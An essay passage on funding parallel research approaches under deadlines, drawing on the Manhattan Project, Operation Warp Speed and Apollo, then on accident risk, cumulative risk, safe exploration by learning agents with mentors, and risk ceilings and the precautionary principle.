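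Twelve days mattered a great deal if Germany was about to build a bomb. Conant told Bush that a three-month delay might be fatal, because a dozen bombs dropped on England could make an invasion possible. He also reasoned that if several approaches were likely to work, the Germans would probably succeed with one of them. Having several promising approaches therefore made the matter more urgent, as well as making it hard to choose among them. He added that if bombs would only supplement other weapons, there would be much less need to spend so heavily. Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but Conant could not have known that.

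Conant also had a less lofty reason for caution. Hershberg reports that he expected scientists whose approach lost its funding to complain to other leading physicists, or even to the public, which would have been disastrous for a secret project. A group that supports every approach may therefore be doing so partly to avoid a quarrel.

On May 23, 1942, Conant met the leaders of the different approaches. They thought six bombs might be ready by July 1944, a year before the first test took place. In the US Department of Energy's official history of the project, Gosling writes that the committee recommended pursuing every approach because it could not identify a front-runner, and adds that funds were readily available. President Roosevelt approved the plan on June 17, asking only whether Bush had the money.

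Conant distrusted this neat account. When the journalist Stephane Groueff interviewed him in 1965 (*Interview with Dr. James Conant*), he remembered nothing about the meeting and was amazed that historians claimed to know what he had been thinking. He insisted that the committee made the recommendation and that he did not vote. He also pointed out that the committee had recommended the full programme only *if* the urgency justified it. The bomb needed workers and materials that other parts of the war effort also needed, and he thought only the president could weigh one against the other. Conant didn't know how carefully Roosevelt had considered this opportunity cost.

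### The favourite that lost

The centrifuge had been an early favourite. An American report from before the main programme, now at the National Security Archive, ranked the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion above other methods, but acknowledged that another might turn out better. British scientists were more sceptical of the centrifuge because nobody had built such precise machinery outside a laboratory.

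According to the US Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, the chemist Harold Urey estimated that a plant producing 100 grams of uranium-235 a day would need 6,000 centrifuges, and the manufacturer, Westinghouse, offered to make 1,000 a month. By the autumn of 1942, however, the experimental machine was separating only 60% of the amount theory predicted, so the plant might need 25,000 centrifuges. At that rate, making them would take about two years instead of six months. The full-scale model also shook violently at certain speeds, its seals leaked, and its motors and bearings kept failing.

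In late October Conant called the centrifuge the "weakest horse". On November 12, the committee in charge approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation and left the centrifuge with a small research budget. Its supporters tried repeatedly to revive it, until General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, decided in January 1944 that further work was not justified. The committee had followed something close to a sensible stopping rule, since it compared the machine's performance with a prediction, had a better use for the money, and kept a little work going.

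Scherer notes that poorer countries later came to prefer the centrifuge, so the approach was sound. Dropping it was still reasonable, because the Americans needed a plant within two or three years and the centrifuge would not have provided one in time.

Electromagnetic separation had meanwhile taken the lead. *The Manhattan Project*, Gosling's history, records that the committee considered backing only this method until Conant dissuaded it. Two writers on defence economics later claimed that the method that produced the first bomb's material had at first seemed among the least promising. Scherer points out that they never named the method or gave a date, and that the ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Their account is therefore too simple, but the changes do support Conant's reluctance to trust the ranking in any one month.

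| Approach | Prospects in 1941–42 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Early favourite, weakest by October 1942 | Cut back in November 1942, ended in January 1944 |
| Gaseous diffusion | Among the best in December 1941 | Produced partly enriched uranium from January 1945 |
| Electromagnetic separation | In the lead by the summer of 1942 | Produced the final uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
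| Thermal diffusion | Left out at the start | Added in 1944 as a first stage |
| Plutonium from reactors | Conant had strong doubts | Supplied the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |

It made sense to pursue uranium and plutonium together because their difficulties were different, so one bad discovery was unlikely to rule out both. Scientists understood uranium fairly well but could hardly separate its isotopes. They could separate plutonium by ordinary chemistry but knew almost nothing about it.

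### Material without a bomb

The project also had alternatives for setting off the material. The gun design fires one piece of material into another. The implosion design uses explosives to squeeze a core from all sides, which nobody had done with the necessary symmetry. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, gave priority to a plutonium gun because one that worked would need only small changes to use uranium. He assigned a small group to implosion as a backup, and an even smaller one to the hydrogen bomb, which he did not expect to be ready during the war.

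In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor, which underwent spontaneous fission (atoms splitting without being hit) five times as often as earlier samples. A gun would therefore bring the pieces together too slowly, and the bomb would fizzle. By July, Oppenheimer and Groves had accepted that a plutonium gun would never work. The uranium plants were also in serious trouble, so, as Lenfle describes it, the project had no bomb design for its plutonium and too little uranium for the gun design.

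The discovery about plutonium was a serious setback because it removed one of the possible pairings of material and design, and a backup is worth less when it fits only one part of the plan. Suppose there are two materials and two designs, each with an independent 70% chance of working. If either design can use either material, the chance of getting a bomb is 0.91 × 0.91, or 83%. If each design needs a different material, the chance is 1 − 0.51², or 74%.

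Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks, building on important findings that the small backup group had already produced. He told Groves that the new measurements might be wrong, so the plutonium gun was set aside in a way that could be reversed. For a month, the laboratory would keep the people and equipment it needed to return to the gun without losing more than another month.

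The uranium side recovered in a different way, by combining rival methods. The physicist Philip Abelson had been working for the Navy on thermal diffusion, which uses heat to separate the two kinds of uranium. The project's leaders had passed over this method at the start. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it only to enrich uranium slightly before it went into the other plants. Groves ordered 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant and gave the builders 90 days. By April 1945 the best arrangement was to pass uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

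Lenfle thinks this combination very probably saved the uranium bomb, and he criticises Nelson and later economists for treating parallel approaches as rivals from which a manager picks one. The physicist Henry Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, explains why a mixture can be better. The early stages of separation handle large quantities, so equipment and power matter most, while the later stages handle small quantities, so convenience matters more. The processes could be combined only because each took in uranium and put out slightly richer uranium. Two half-finished proofs of a theorem, or two half-designed drugs, usually can't be combined this way.

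The Manhattan Project's first test, on July 16, 1945, used a plutonium implosion bomb. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on August 6 used uranium in a gun-type design, and the one dropped on Nagasaki three days later used plutonium again. The two approaches produced bombs within a month of each other, so in hindsight pursuing both saved the project very little time. Funding both may still have been the right decision, because in the summer of 1944 both looked as though they might fail.

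### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020, the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to have Covid-19 vaccines ready by early 2021. Researchers around the world were already working on more than 100 candidates. The programme planned to support eight, two for each of four technologies. One delivers messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the coronavirus. Two others carry the instructions inside a different virus, one using a virus that cannot reproduce and the other a weakened virus that can. The fourth injects a protein from the coronavirus, along with a substance that strengthens the immune response.

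Under this plan, if one company made a mistake, a second was using the same technology, and if a technology didn't work, there were three others. A candidate also needed promising results from animals or early human trials, the ability to start a large trial in 2020, and a realistic chance of producing 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. These conditions excluded most of the 100 candidates, including some that might have become excellent vaccines a few years later.

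The programme signed large contracts for six candidates and never filled the places for weakened viruses. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, dropped both of its candidates of that kind in January 2021 after they produced weak immune responses. The six fared as follows:

| Candidate | Technology | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | Authorised in December 2020 |
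| Moderna | mRNA | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Virus that cannot reproduce | Authorised in February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Virus that cannot reproduce | Never authorised, though Britain approved it in December 2020 |
| Novavax | Protein | Authorised in July 2022 after manufacturing delays |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Delayed by a weak response in older people and never authorised |

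By autumn 2020 the programme's budget had grown to about $18 billion. Much of this paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so that doses would be waiting if a trial succeeded. Pfizer took no government money for development, but the government had agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the company's vaccine succeeded.

The successful COVID-19 vaccines would have been hard to pick in advance. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine, and Moderna had never brought a product to market. A government that backed only the most experienced manufacturers might have chosen Merck and Sanofi, neither of which had a vaccine ready in the first year.

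The portfolio was less diverse than it looks in the table. All six candidates trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein, so they could all have failed together if that had been a poor target. The scientists had good reasons for choosing it, partly from work on related viruses. Two of the candidates also shared a factory, and this did cause trouble. Workers at the Baltimore plant, run by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions, mixed up ingredients from the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines and spoiled up to 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses.

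During the pandemic, the economists Michael Kremer, Christopher Snyder and several colleagues argued for much larger investments in both vaccine candidates and factories, reasoning that a month without a vaccine cost far more than spare manufacturing capacity. Under the funding rule from earlier, the number of candidates the government should fund depends on their chance of success. Suppose a vaccine is worth $1 trillion, each candidate costs $2 billion, and the candidates are independent. If each has a 20% chance, the government should fund 21, since six would give only a 74% chance of at least one success. If each has a 50% chance, it should fund eight, the number Warp Speed originally planned.

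These figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that backing six candidates was not extravagant. They also leave out the value of a second and third success. Several working vaccines were much more useful than one because one company could not supply everyone quickly, whereas several correct solutions to the twelve researchers' problem would be little more useful than one.

### One way to the Moon

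In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA considered three main methods. In direct ascent, one enormous rocket would send a complete spacecraft to land on the Moon and return. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, two smaller rockets would launch separately, and astronauts would join or refuel the parts near Earth before the whole craft flew to the Moon. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, one of the smaller rockets would carry a main ship and a light lander. Two astronauts would take the lander down, return to the main ship in lunar orbit, and leave the lander behind.

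The third plan was unpopular at first. No spacecraft had met another in orbit, and if the meeting failed near the Moon, nobody could rescue the crew. But landing a small craft takes much less fuel than landing the ship that will bring everyone home. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, argued for the idea for more than a year, and further studies gradually persuaded his colleagues. Wernher von Braun, whose team was designing the rockets and had favoured meeting in Earth orbit, changed his mind in June 1962. In July, NASA announced that it had chosen lunar-orbit rendezvous, which it estimated would be ready months earlier than the other plans and save more than $1 billion on a programme of about $10 billion.

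NASA could not easily have followed Conant's advice. The landing method determined how large the rocket had to be, how many launches each mission needed, and what kind of spacecraft to build. Developing two plans would have meant designing two different spacecraft and, if one plan was direct ascent, a second giant rocket. Even then, NASA would have learned which plan was better only after spending most of the money. Klein advised choosing the best initial estimate in this situation. Von Braun also warned that the programme was already losing time because nobody could finish designing the spacecraft until NASA decided.

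The choice was also less uncertain than the one in 1942. Engineers could calculate the weight and fuel for each plan, and none depended on an unknown property of a new element. When the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, continued to object, NASA spent part of the autumn studying the alternatives again before confirming its decision in November. Paper studies cost little, so NASA could compare several plans at that stage. It tested the riskiest part of the chosen plan, the rendezvous, separately when two Gemini spacecraft met in Earth orbit in December 1965, more than three years before Apollo 11 landed.

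Within its overall plan, NASA could still keep alternatives open for any component that was cheap enough to duplicate. For the twelve researchers, this suggests asking at which level they have the resources to try a second approach. They may have to choose one overall plan, but they could still try two ways of carrying out its most doubtful step.

### Why three successes are weak evidence

All three programmes reached their goals, which is a large part of why people still write about them. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010) describes the American project as the only successful atomic bomb effort of the Second World War. French physicists had done important early work, but Germany occupied their country in 1940. Britain could not afford a full programme while it was fighting for survival. Choosing too few approaches did not cause either failure, so comparing the American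 project with theirs would mostly show the effects of money and safety from invasion.

A fair test would need a list of urgent programmes chosen without regard to how they ended, including those that tried many approaches and failed. The list would include the search for an HIV vaccine, which has tried several technologies since the 1980s without producing a licensed vaccine. Trying several couldn't help if none of them could overcome the virus's ability to change and hide. Even the three famous cases don't all support trying many approaches, since Apollo succeeded after choosing one plan.

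The budgets were also exceptional. Lenfle describes the Manhattan Project's resources as almost unlimited and thinks this made a large parallel effort easier. The whole project cost about $2 billion, four times the $500 million that the five approaches were expected to cost in May 1942, although the total also covered bomb design and much else. Even so, people and materials were limited. Conant remembered a tremendous struggle to get top priority for the bomb, at the expense of many other things the military needed. Because the twelve researchers' total effort is fixed, their position is closer to that of the officials whose programmes lost priority to the bomb.

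None of these programmes tried everything. By 1941 physicists had identified seven ways of separating uranium, and the Manhattan Project eventually used three on a large scale. Warp Speed rejected most of the available vaccines before it began. The two parallel programmes do support funding more than one approach when several look about equally good and time matters more than money, because doing so protected them against surprises. This also required someone with an overview who could move people and combine results, as Oppenheimer and Groves did in 1944.

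Working fast also meant taking safety risks. In November 1942 Conant learned that physicists were building the first reactor in the middle of Chicago, under the stands of the university's football stadium. Hershberg reports that Conant's face supposedly turned white, but he thought it was too late to stop the experiment for safety reasons. The reactor worked without an accident, and so did the first bomb, which some of the project's physicists had once feared might ignite the atmosphere.

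## What changes when trying an approach could itself cause a catastrophe?

In the examples so far, the twelve researchers have lost only time and effort when an approach failed. Some approaches also carry an accident risk, q, the probability that trying the approach causes a catastrophe. Some designers of the first atomic bomb, for example, once feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, which would have left nobody to try another approach.

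### When is the risk worth taking?

Suppose that approach F is dangerous and the others are safe. Nine of the twelve researchers work on A and one works on each of three other safe approaches, which gives them a 48% chance of success. Let W be this baseline probability of a good outcome if nobody tries F. A thirteenth researcher now offers to work on F without pay. Working alone, she has about a 2% chance, s, of solving the problem if every other approach fails.

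If there is no accident, the chance of a good outcome with F is W + (1 − W)s, or 49.04%. There is no accident with probability 1 − q, so trying F helps only if:

(1 − q)(W + (1 − W)s) > W

Solving for q gives:

q < (1 − W)s / (W + (1 − W)s)

With W at 0.48 and s at 0.02, this is 0.0104/0.4904, or about 2.1%. The group should turn the volunteer down if the accident risk is any higher, even though she costs nothing.

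F adds about one percentage point to the chance of success, because it matters only in the 52% of cases where the other approaches fail, and it works in 2% of those. Each percentage point of accident risk lowers the chance of success by about half a point, because about half the time an accident would destroy a success. The size of the stakes doesn't affect the comparison, because V multiplies both sides of the inequality.

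The break-even risk is lower if F uses people who could work on something else. If the researcher on D had to move to F, and F was no more likely to work than D, the group would gain nothing from the move, so no accident risk would be acceptable.

The 2.1% also rests on three assumptions about the accident. It ends all chance of success, it is no worse than the catastrophe the group is trying to prevent, and it is independent of whether F or any other approach would have worked. Changing one assumption at a time gives different break-even risks:

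| What an accident does | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Ends all chance of success and is as bad as the original catastrophe | 2.1% |
| Leaves the group with a 24% chance of success | 4.2% |
| Is as much worse than failure as failure is worse than success | 0.7% |
| Can happen only in cases where F would have worked | 1.0% |

The third row might apply if failure would kill many people but an accident would kill everyone. The last row fits an approach that is dangerous because it is powerful, so an accident is most likely when the underlying idea is right. At the break-even point, half of the cases in which F might have rescued the group would be accidents.

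The formula also allows more risk when W is low, so a pessimist could use it to justify dangerous risks. It requires a value for q, which is seldom known.

### Small risks add up

Suppose ten volunteers each propose a different dangerous approach with a 2% chance of success and a 2% accident risk. Each accident risk is just below the 2.1% limit, so a reviewer who looked at the proposals one at a time would approve all ten.

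The chance of at least one accident would then be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. The ten approaches would raise the group's chance of success from 48% to 57.5% if there were no accidents, but the risk of accidents would reduce it to 47%, which is lower than if the group tried none of them.

Only the first two are worth trying. Each added approach raises the chance that the group will succeed without the next one, so the next one is less likely to be needed, and an accident with it is more likely to prevent a success that would otherwise have happened. After two, the break-even risk has fallen to 1.96%, and the third approach is too risky to add. Even the best choice, trying two, raises the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

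These figures assume that the accidents are independent. If all ten approaches used the same dangerous material, and either all of them would cause an accident or none would, the overall accident risk would be 2% instead of 18%. Trying all ten would then give a 56% chance of success, provided that their successes were still independent. The reviewer therefore needs to ask about shared dangers, which can be better than ten separate ones, as well as shared weaknesses that make approaches fail together.

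Risk also builds up within a single approach. If F requires 100 experiments, each with an accident risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one accident is 9.5%. To keep that chance below 2%, the risk per experiment would have to be no more than about 0.02%.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build this into their measure of success. They study a program that learns while it acts, and judge it by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at every step. Learning theory more often requires only that the average error per step shrinks towards zero, which is too weak when one error can be fatal. Suppose the risk is 1/2 at the second step, 1/3 at the third, 1/4 at the fourth and so on. By the thousandth step, the average risk per step is about 0.65%, but the chance of having survived every step is one in a thousand.

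### Safer approaches first

The thirteenth researcher could also wait until the group has finished its safe approaches, and try F only if they all fail. An accident with F then couldn't undo a success from a safe approach. With an accident risk of 2%, trying F immediately gives a 48.1% chance of a good outcome, while waiting gives 49.0%. At a risk of 20%, the chances are 39.2% and 48.8%.

Waiting may leave too little time for F. But if the accident risk is 2%, waiting is better if the chance of having time for F afterwards is above about 6%. At a risk of 0.5%, that chance must be above 77%. Researchers can therefore start a nearly safe approach early, but should almost always delay one close to the break-even risk.

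Accident risk changes the rule for choosing an order. Earlier, when A had a 50% chance of success and took ten months, and B had a 10% chance and took one month, starting with B saved half a month on average. If B also has a 2% accident risk, the overall chance of success is 53.9% when starting with B and 54.9% when starting with A. Saving half a month isn't worth losing that percentage point unless the deadline is very close.

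If every remaining approach is dangerous, the group should start with the one that has the highest chance of success relative to its accident risk. Suppose approach G has a 30% chance of success and a 3% chance of causing an accident, while approach H has a 10% chance of success and a 0.5% chance of an accident. G's ratio is 10 to 1 and H's is 20 to 1, so the group should start with H, even though H is much less likely to work. The overall chance of success is then 36.9%, slightly better than the 36.7% from starting with G. This resembles Weitzman's rule for ordering approaches, with accident risk in place of cost.

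At a 20% accident risk, F is far above the 2.1% limit but still slightly useful as a last resort. That result depends on the group knowing that everything else has failed and that an accident would be no worse than the catastrophe already coming. Both are hard to establish. A group can easily mistake a delay for a failure, and if the safe approaches still have some chance of working, trying F could destroy that chance.

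### The fate of an agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) also gives a mathematical result about trying everything without limit. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent chooses actions, receives a reward after each one and tries to learn which actions bring the most reward. Much of the theory assumes that the agent can get back to any situation from any other, so it can recover from every mistake. The paper drops this assumption.

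Cohen and colleagues consider "asymptotically optimal" agents. Such an agent is certain to end up acting as well as possible from whatever position it is then in, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This standard is quite lenient, because an agent that falls into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible inside the trap. Even so, they prove that the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1 if the environment meets a condition explained below.

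To illustrate the proof, suppose an agent has pressed a red button nine times and gained nothing. In one possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, the tenth press brings the highest possible reward forever. If the agent never pressed the button again, it would fall short in that environment forever, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to press a tenth time. If nothing good happens, the same argument applies to the eleventh press, and so on without end. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma, and it covers sequences of actions as well as single ones.

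Now suppose each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 presses and about 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the presses continue.

The theorem has two important qualifications:

- The real environment must contain no "heaven", meaning no course of action that comes close to the highest possible reward forever. An agent that found one could safely stop exploring.
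- Destruction must remain possible. The agent must keep meeting recognisable situations in which some course of action has at least a fixed chance of destroying it. If such situations stop arising, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They point out that a person with a pen has the means of self-destruction, so an agent without any such means must have lost a great many ordinary abilities.

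Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to act optimally on average over time. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

The child was right not to jump, but he had to give up certainty to make that choice. The twelve can give it up too, because they have a deadline, know a good deal about how the world works, and don't need a method that would succeed in every conceivable world. The theorem doesn't determine how many dangerous approaches they should try, but it rules out returning to every approach for as long as it could conceivably work.

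An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. The second action is worth trying at the start. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the date will never come is about 99%, and trying again isn't worth the reward given up. The agent may miss the better action forever. Cohen and colleagues think an agent that stops exploring because of the risk is behaving reasonably.

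### Asking someone who knows

An agent that can learn only by trying things has no safe way to begin. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing distinguishes the two actions beforehand, no method can do better than guessing, so the agent needs information from a source other than trial and error.

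Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is more likely to let the mentor choose the next action and watch what happens. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the designers must trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they fear. Mentee is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, so the result shows what is possible in principle, but nobody could run the method in full.

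In a 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They construct a case with many kinds of situation, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one kind doesn't help with the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

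Plaut and colleagues assume throughout that advice carries over to similar situations. Their results also require the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent can then rely on what it has learned when a situation is familiar and ask for help when it isn't. Over a long enough period, its total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

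All of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they are worth little if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can act as an almost perfectly safe mentor for a task, it may be better not to attempt it.

That is a serious problem for research, since nobody has carried out approach F before. The twelve could still find people who have handled its most dangerous step in other work. They would do better to copy how those people work than just ask them to veto bad ideas. Cohen and colleagues observe that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger.

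*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and must choose between acting and abstaining. Abstaining is always safe and earns nothing, while acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts in the first round, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Their agent acts only in situations fairly close to one where it knows that acting works, which limits how bad a mistake can be. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, there is no safe way to learn and the agent can only abstain.

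For the twelve, this supports starting with small experiments that resemble ones people have already done safely. But without F they still have a 52% chance of catastrophe, so "if in doubt, do nothing" can't settle the matter. They have to compare the danger of trying F with the danger of going without it.

### When no news is good news

Economists have studied a milder version of the problem, in which accidents are expensive but people survive them. In Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* (2015), a company can keep a reliable old machine with known running costs or try a new one that may be better. In the simplest version, a good new machine never breaks down and costs nothing to run, while a bad one breaks down at random. One breakdown proves that the machine is bad, and until then each day of use makes it a little more likely that the machine is good.

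Keller and Rady's real-world example is the lithium-ion battery. After these batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350.

The company should try the new machine only if the chance that it is bad is below some cut-off. Suppose the old machine costs $1 million a year, a bad new machine breaks down once a year on average, and the company discounts future costs at 5% a year. Keller and Rady's formula then gives these cut-offs:

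| Cost of one breakdown | Try the new machine if the chance that it is bad is below |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 70% |
| $100 million | 17.5% |
| $1 billion | 2.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.002% |

When breakdowns are cheap, the company can try a machine that is probably bad, because it will find out quickly and switch back. As breakdowns become more expensive, the cut-off falls towards zero, because the benefit is fixed at $1 million a year. But for the twelve, a successful approach would prevent a catastrophe as large as the accident, so their break-even risk doesn't shrink as the stakes grow.

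Keller and Rady also find that companies that can see each other's results will try the new machine at worse odds than a company on its own would. This makes sense if each company pays for its own breakdowns and they all benefit from the information, but it would be alarming if one company's breakdown could destroy them all.

A safe record is also informative only about the conditions in which people obtained it. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) considers someone who draws on a reserve that will collapse if it falls below an unknown level. She risks collapse, and learns more about where that level is, only when the reserve reaches a new low. Similarly, if the twelve have safely run an experiment a hundred times at one temperature, they may have learned very little about what happens at a higher one.

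### When harm arrives late

In both of those models, people find out about the harm as soon as they cause it. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study disasters that people can set off without knowing it. They compare this to skating on thin ice that cracks some time before it breaks. A skater who turns back after the first crack will be closer to the shore when the ice breaks, but in their model the skater can't see the crack. Their main practical example is the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the point beyond which it will melt.

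They call the probability that past actions have already triggered a disaster the "legacy of the past". If 1 − F is the chance that nothing has been triggered, judged before anyone has seen how things turn out, and p is the chance of having seen no disaster by now, the legacy is:

1 − (1 − F)/p

Suppose an experiment has a 2% chance of triggering a disaster, which would take ten years on average to appear. The probability that nothing appears in the first year is 0.98 + 0.02 × e^(−0.1), or 99.8%, so a quiet year lowers the chance that a disaster is already on its way only from 2% to 1.8%. After ten quiet years, that chance is still 0.7%. If the average delay were a month, three quiet months would lower it to 0.1%. A pause after each dangerous step can therefore be very informative or almost useless, depending on how long the harm takes to appear.

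A series of safe trials can mislead people in the same way. Suppose an approach is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and each trial of a dangerous one has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The group runs one trial a month for a year, and nothing goes wrong.

| After twelve quiet months | Harm appears at once | Harm takes ten years on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the approach is dangerous | 22% | 48% |
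| Chance that a disaster is already on its way | 0% | 34% |

Whether harm would appear immediately or after ten years, the group could truthfully say that it had tried the approach twelve times without a problem. If harm would appear immediately, the year gives the group good reason to be more confident. If it would take ten years, the group has learned almost nothing about whether the approach is dangerous, and there is a one in three chance that it has already caused a disaster.

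Liski and Salanié show that when people may already have set off a disaster, what they should do depends on whether they can still reduce the damage. If they can't do much, then the more likely it is that they have already triggered the disaster, the more risk it is rational for them to take, because they may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. In a simulated pandemic where the planner gives priority to production, she lets infections rise to 50 if she knows she hasn't triggered a collapse of the health system, and to 110 if she knows she has.

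If pulling back would greatly reduce the damage, a larger legacy makes the planner more cautious. In another simulation, infections start at 230 and she begins with a complete lockdown. As time passes without a collapse, she grows more confident that none is coming and slowly lets infections return to 230, but no higher. With a larger legacy, she keeps the lockdown longer.

The fatalistic result is unlikely to apply to the twelve, because they gain only if they prevent a disaster, while Liski and Salanié's planner gains something from every day before it. If a total accident is already on its way, nothing the twelve do next makes any difference, so they should choose as if it isn't. Fear that last year's trial was fatal therefore doesn't justify a reckless one this year. If they could still limit the damage, they should stop running trials, prepare for the accident and wait.

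The legacy also depends on when each trial took place, because the effects of a trial from last month have had less time to appear than those of a trial from ten years ago. The group therefore needs a dated record of every dangerous trial. If it only counted the trials that have caused no harm so far, it would treat last month's trial as already proven harmless.

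## How should a limit on dangerous approaches be set?

Approach F was worth trying only if its accident risk was below about 2.1%. The twelve researchers can't use that figure without knowing the risk, and the best-informed person they can ask is the volunteer who wants to do the work. They may therefore want a danger limit, which is a rule that forbids any approach, or any step of one, with an accident risk above some level. They could judge each proposal by its expected value, set a maximum accident risk for all proposals, or adopt a precautionary rule, under which anyone who wants to go ahead must first show that the work is safe.

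### Judging case by case

If the estimates are good, no rule does better than maximizing expected value. Suppose F's accident risk is really 0.1%. Trying F then raises the chance of a good outcome from 48% to 49%. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that increase saves about 80 million lives on average, and those lives would be lost under a stricter rule that excluded F.

But people often estimate accident risks badly, and a mistake can do much more harm than a correct estimate does good. Suppose the volunteer puts F's risk at 1%. If she is right, F raises the chance of a good outcome by about half a percentage point. If the risk is 10%, F lowers it by nearly four points. The group should turn her down if it thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that the risk is 10%.

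The proposals that pass will also tend to be the ones whose risk somebody has underestimated, for the same reason that the best-looking of several options is usually overrated. People who want to run an experiment can usually find a reason why this one is worth the risk.

### A ceiling agreed in advance

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that people should agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposes a particular experiment. His main case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, which some people feared might create a "killer strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Two teams of physicists answered that similar collisions happen in nature, and used the survival of the Moon and the stars to work out how large the risk could be.

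One team of physicists concluded that the risk of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this safe. Kent multiplied that figure by the world's six billion people and got 120 deaths on average. He doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The other team first wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. These figures are upper bounds, and Kent accepts that the true risk may be zero. He objects that the physicists chose their own standard of safety, which he considers a poor one.

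To find a better limit, he starts from British rules on nuclear waste, which cap the risk of an event that would kill about five people at one in a million per year. If the limit falls in proportion as deaths rise, it is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a quadrillion, for an event that would kill six billion. Counting the people who would never be born lowers it to 10⁻²².

A fixed ceiling is hard to adjust to fit a conclusion someone has already reached, and it lets outsiders compare one field with another. However, it ignores the purpose of the experiment, a criticism Kent concedes is partly fair. At Brookhaven, a strict ceiling would at worst have delayed or prevented some discoveries in physics. The twelve researchers would lose much more, because a ceiling of 10⁻¹⁵ would forbid F even if its accident risk were one in a billion. On average, they would give up about 80 million lives to avoid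 losing about four in an accident.

The limit should therefore depend on how dangerous it is to do without the approach. The twelve could still set it before they look at any proposal. They might, for example, cap the total accident risk from all their dangerous work at 1%. The limit has to cover the total because ten proposals that each pass on their own can add up to a risk nobody would have accepted.

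### Does precaution forbid doing nothing?

Under the best-known precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rule is mild, and it is not enough to decide which experiments to forbid.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter version for the small class of cases that risk "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. If people suspect that an action could cause ruin, its supporters must show with near certainty that it won't. Taleb and colleagues would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost–benefit analysis, because the damage from an accident stays local.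 They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, because these can spread and interbreed with wild plants.

This rule is attractive because people can often tell whether harm could spread without knowing how likely it is. But the example of crops shows that the result then depends heavily on what people suspect is harmful. Conventional crops spread too, so Taleb and colleagues have to argue that long selection has made them comparatively safe.

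Because repeated small risks add up, Taleb and colleagues also conclude that we should treat any real risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. This follows only if the risks keep coming at about the same size. A group that takes a one in 10,000 risk once and then stops has a one in 10,000 chance of ruin. If it keeps taking risks but each is half the size of the last, the total never reaches two in 10,000.

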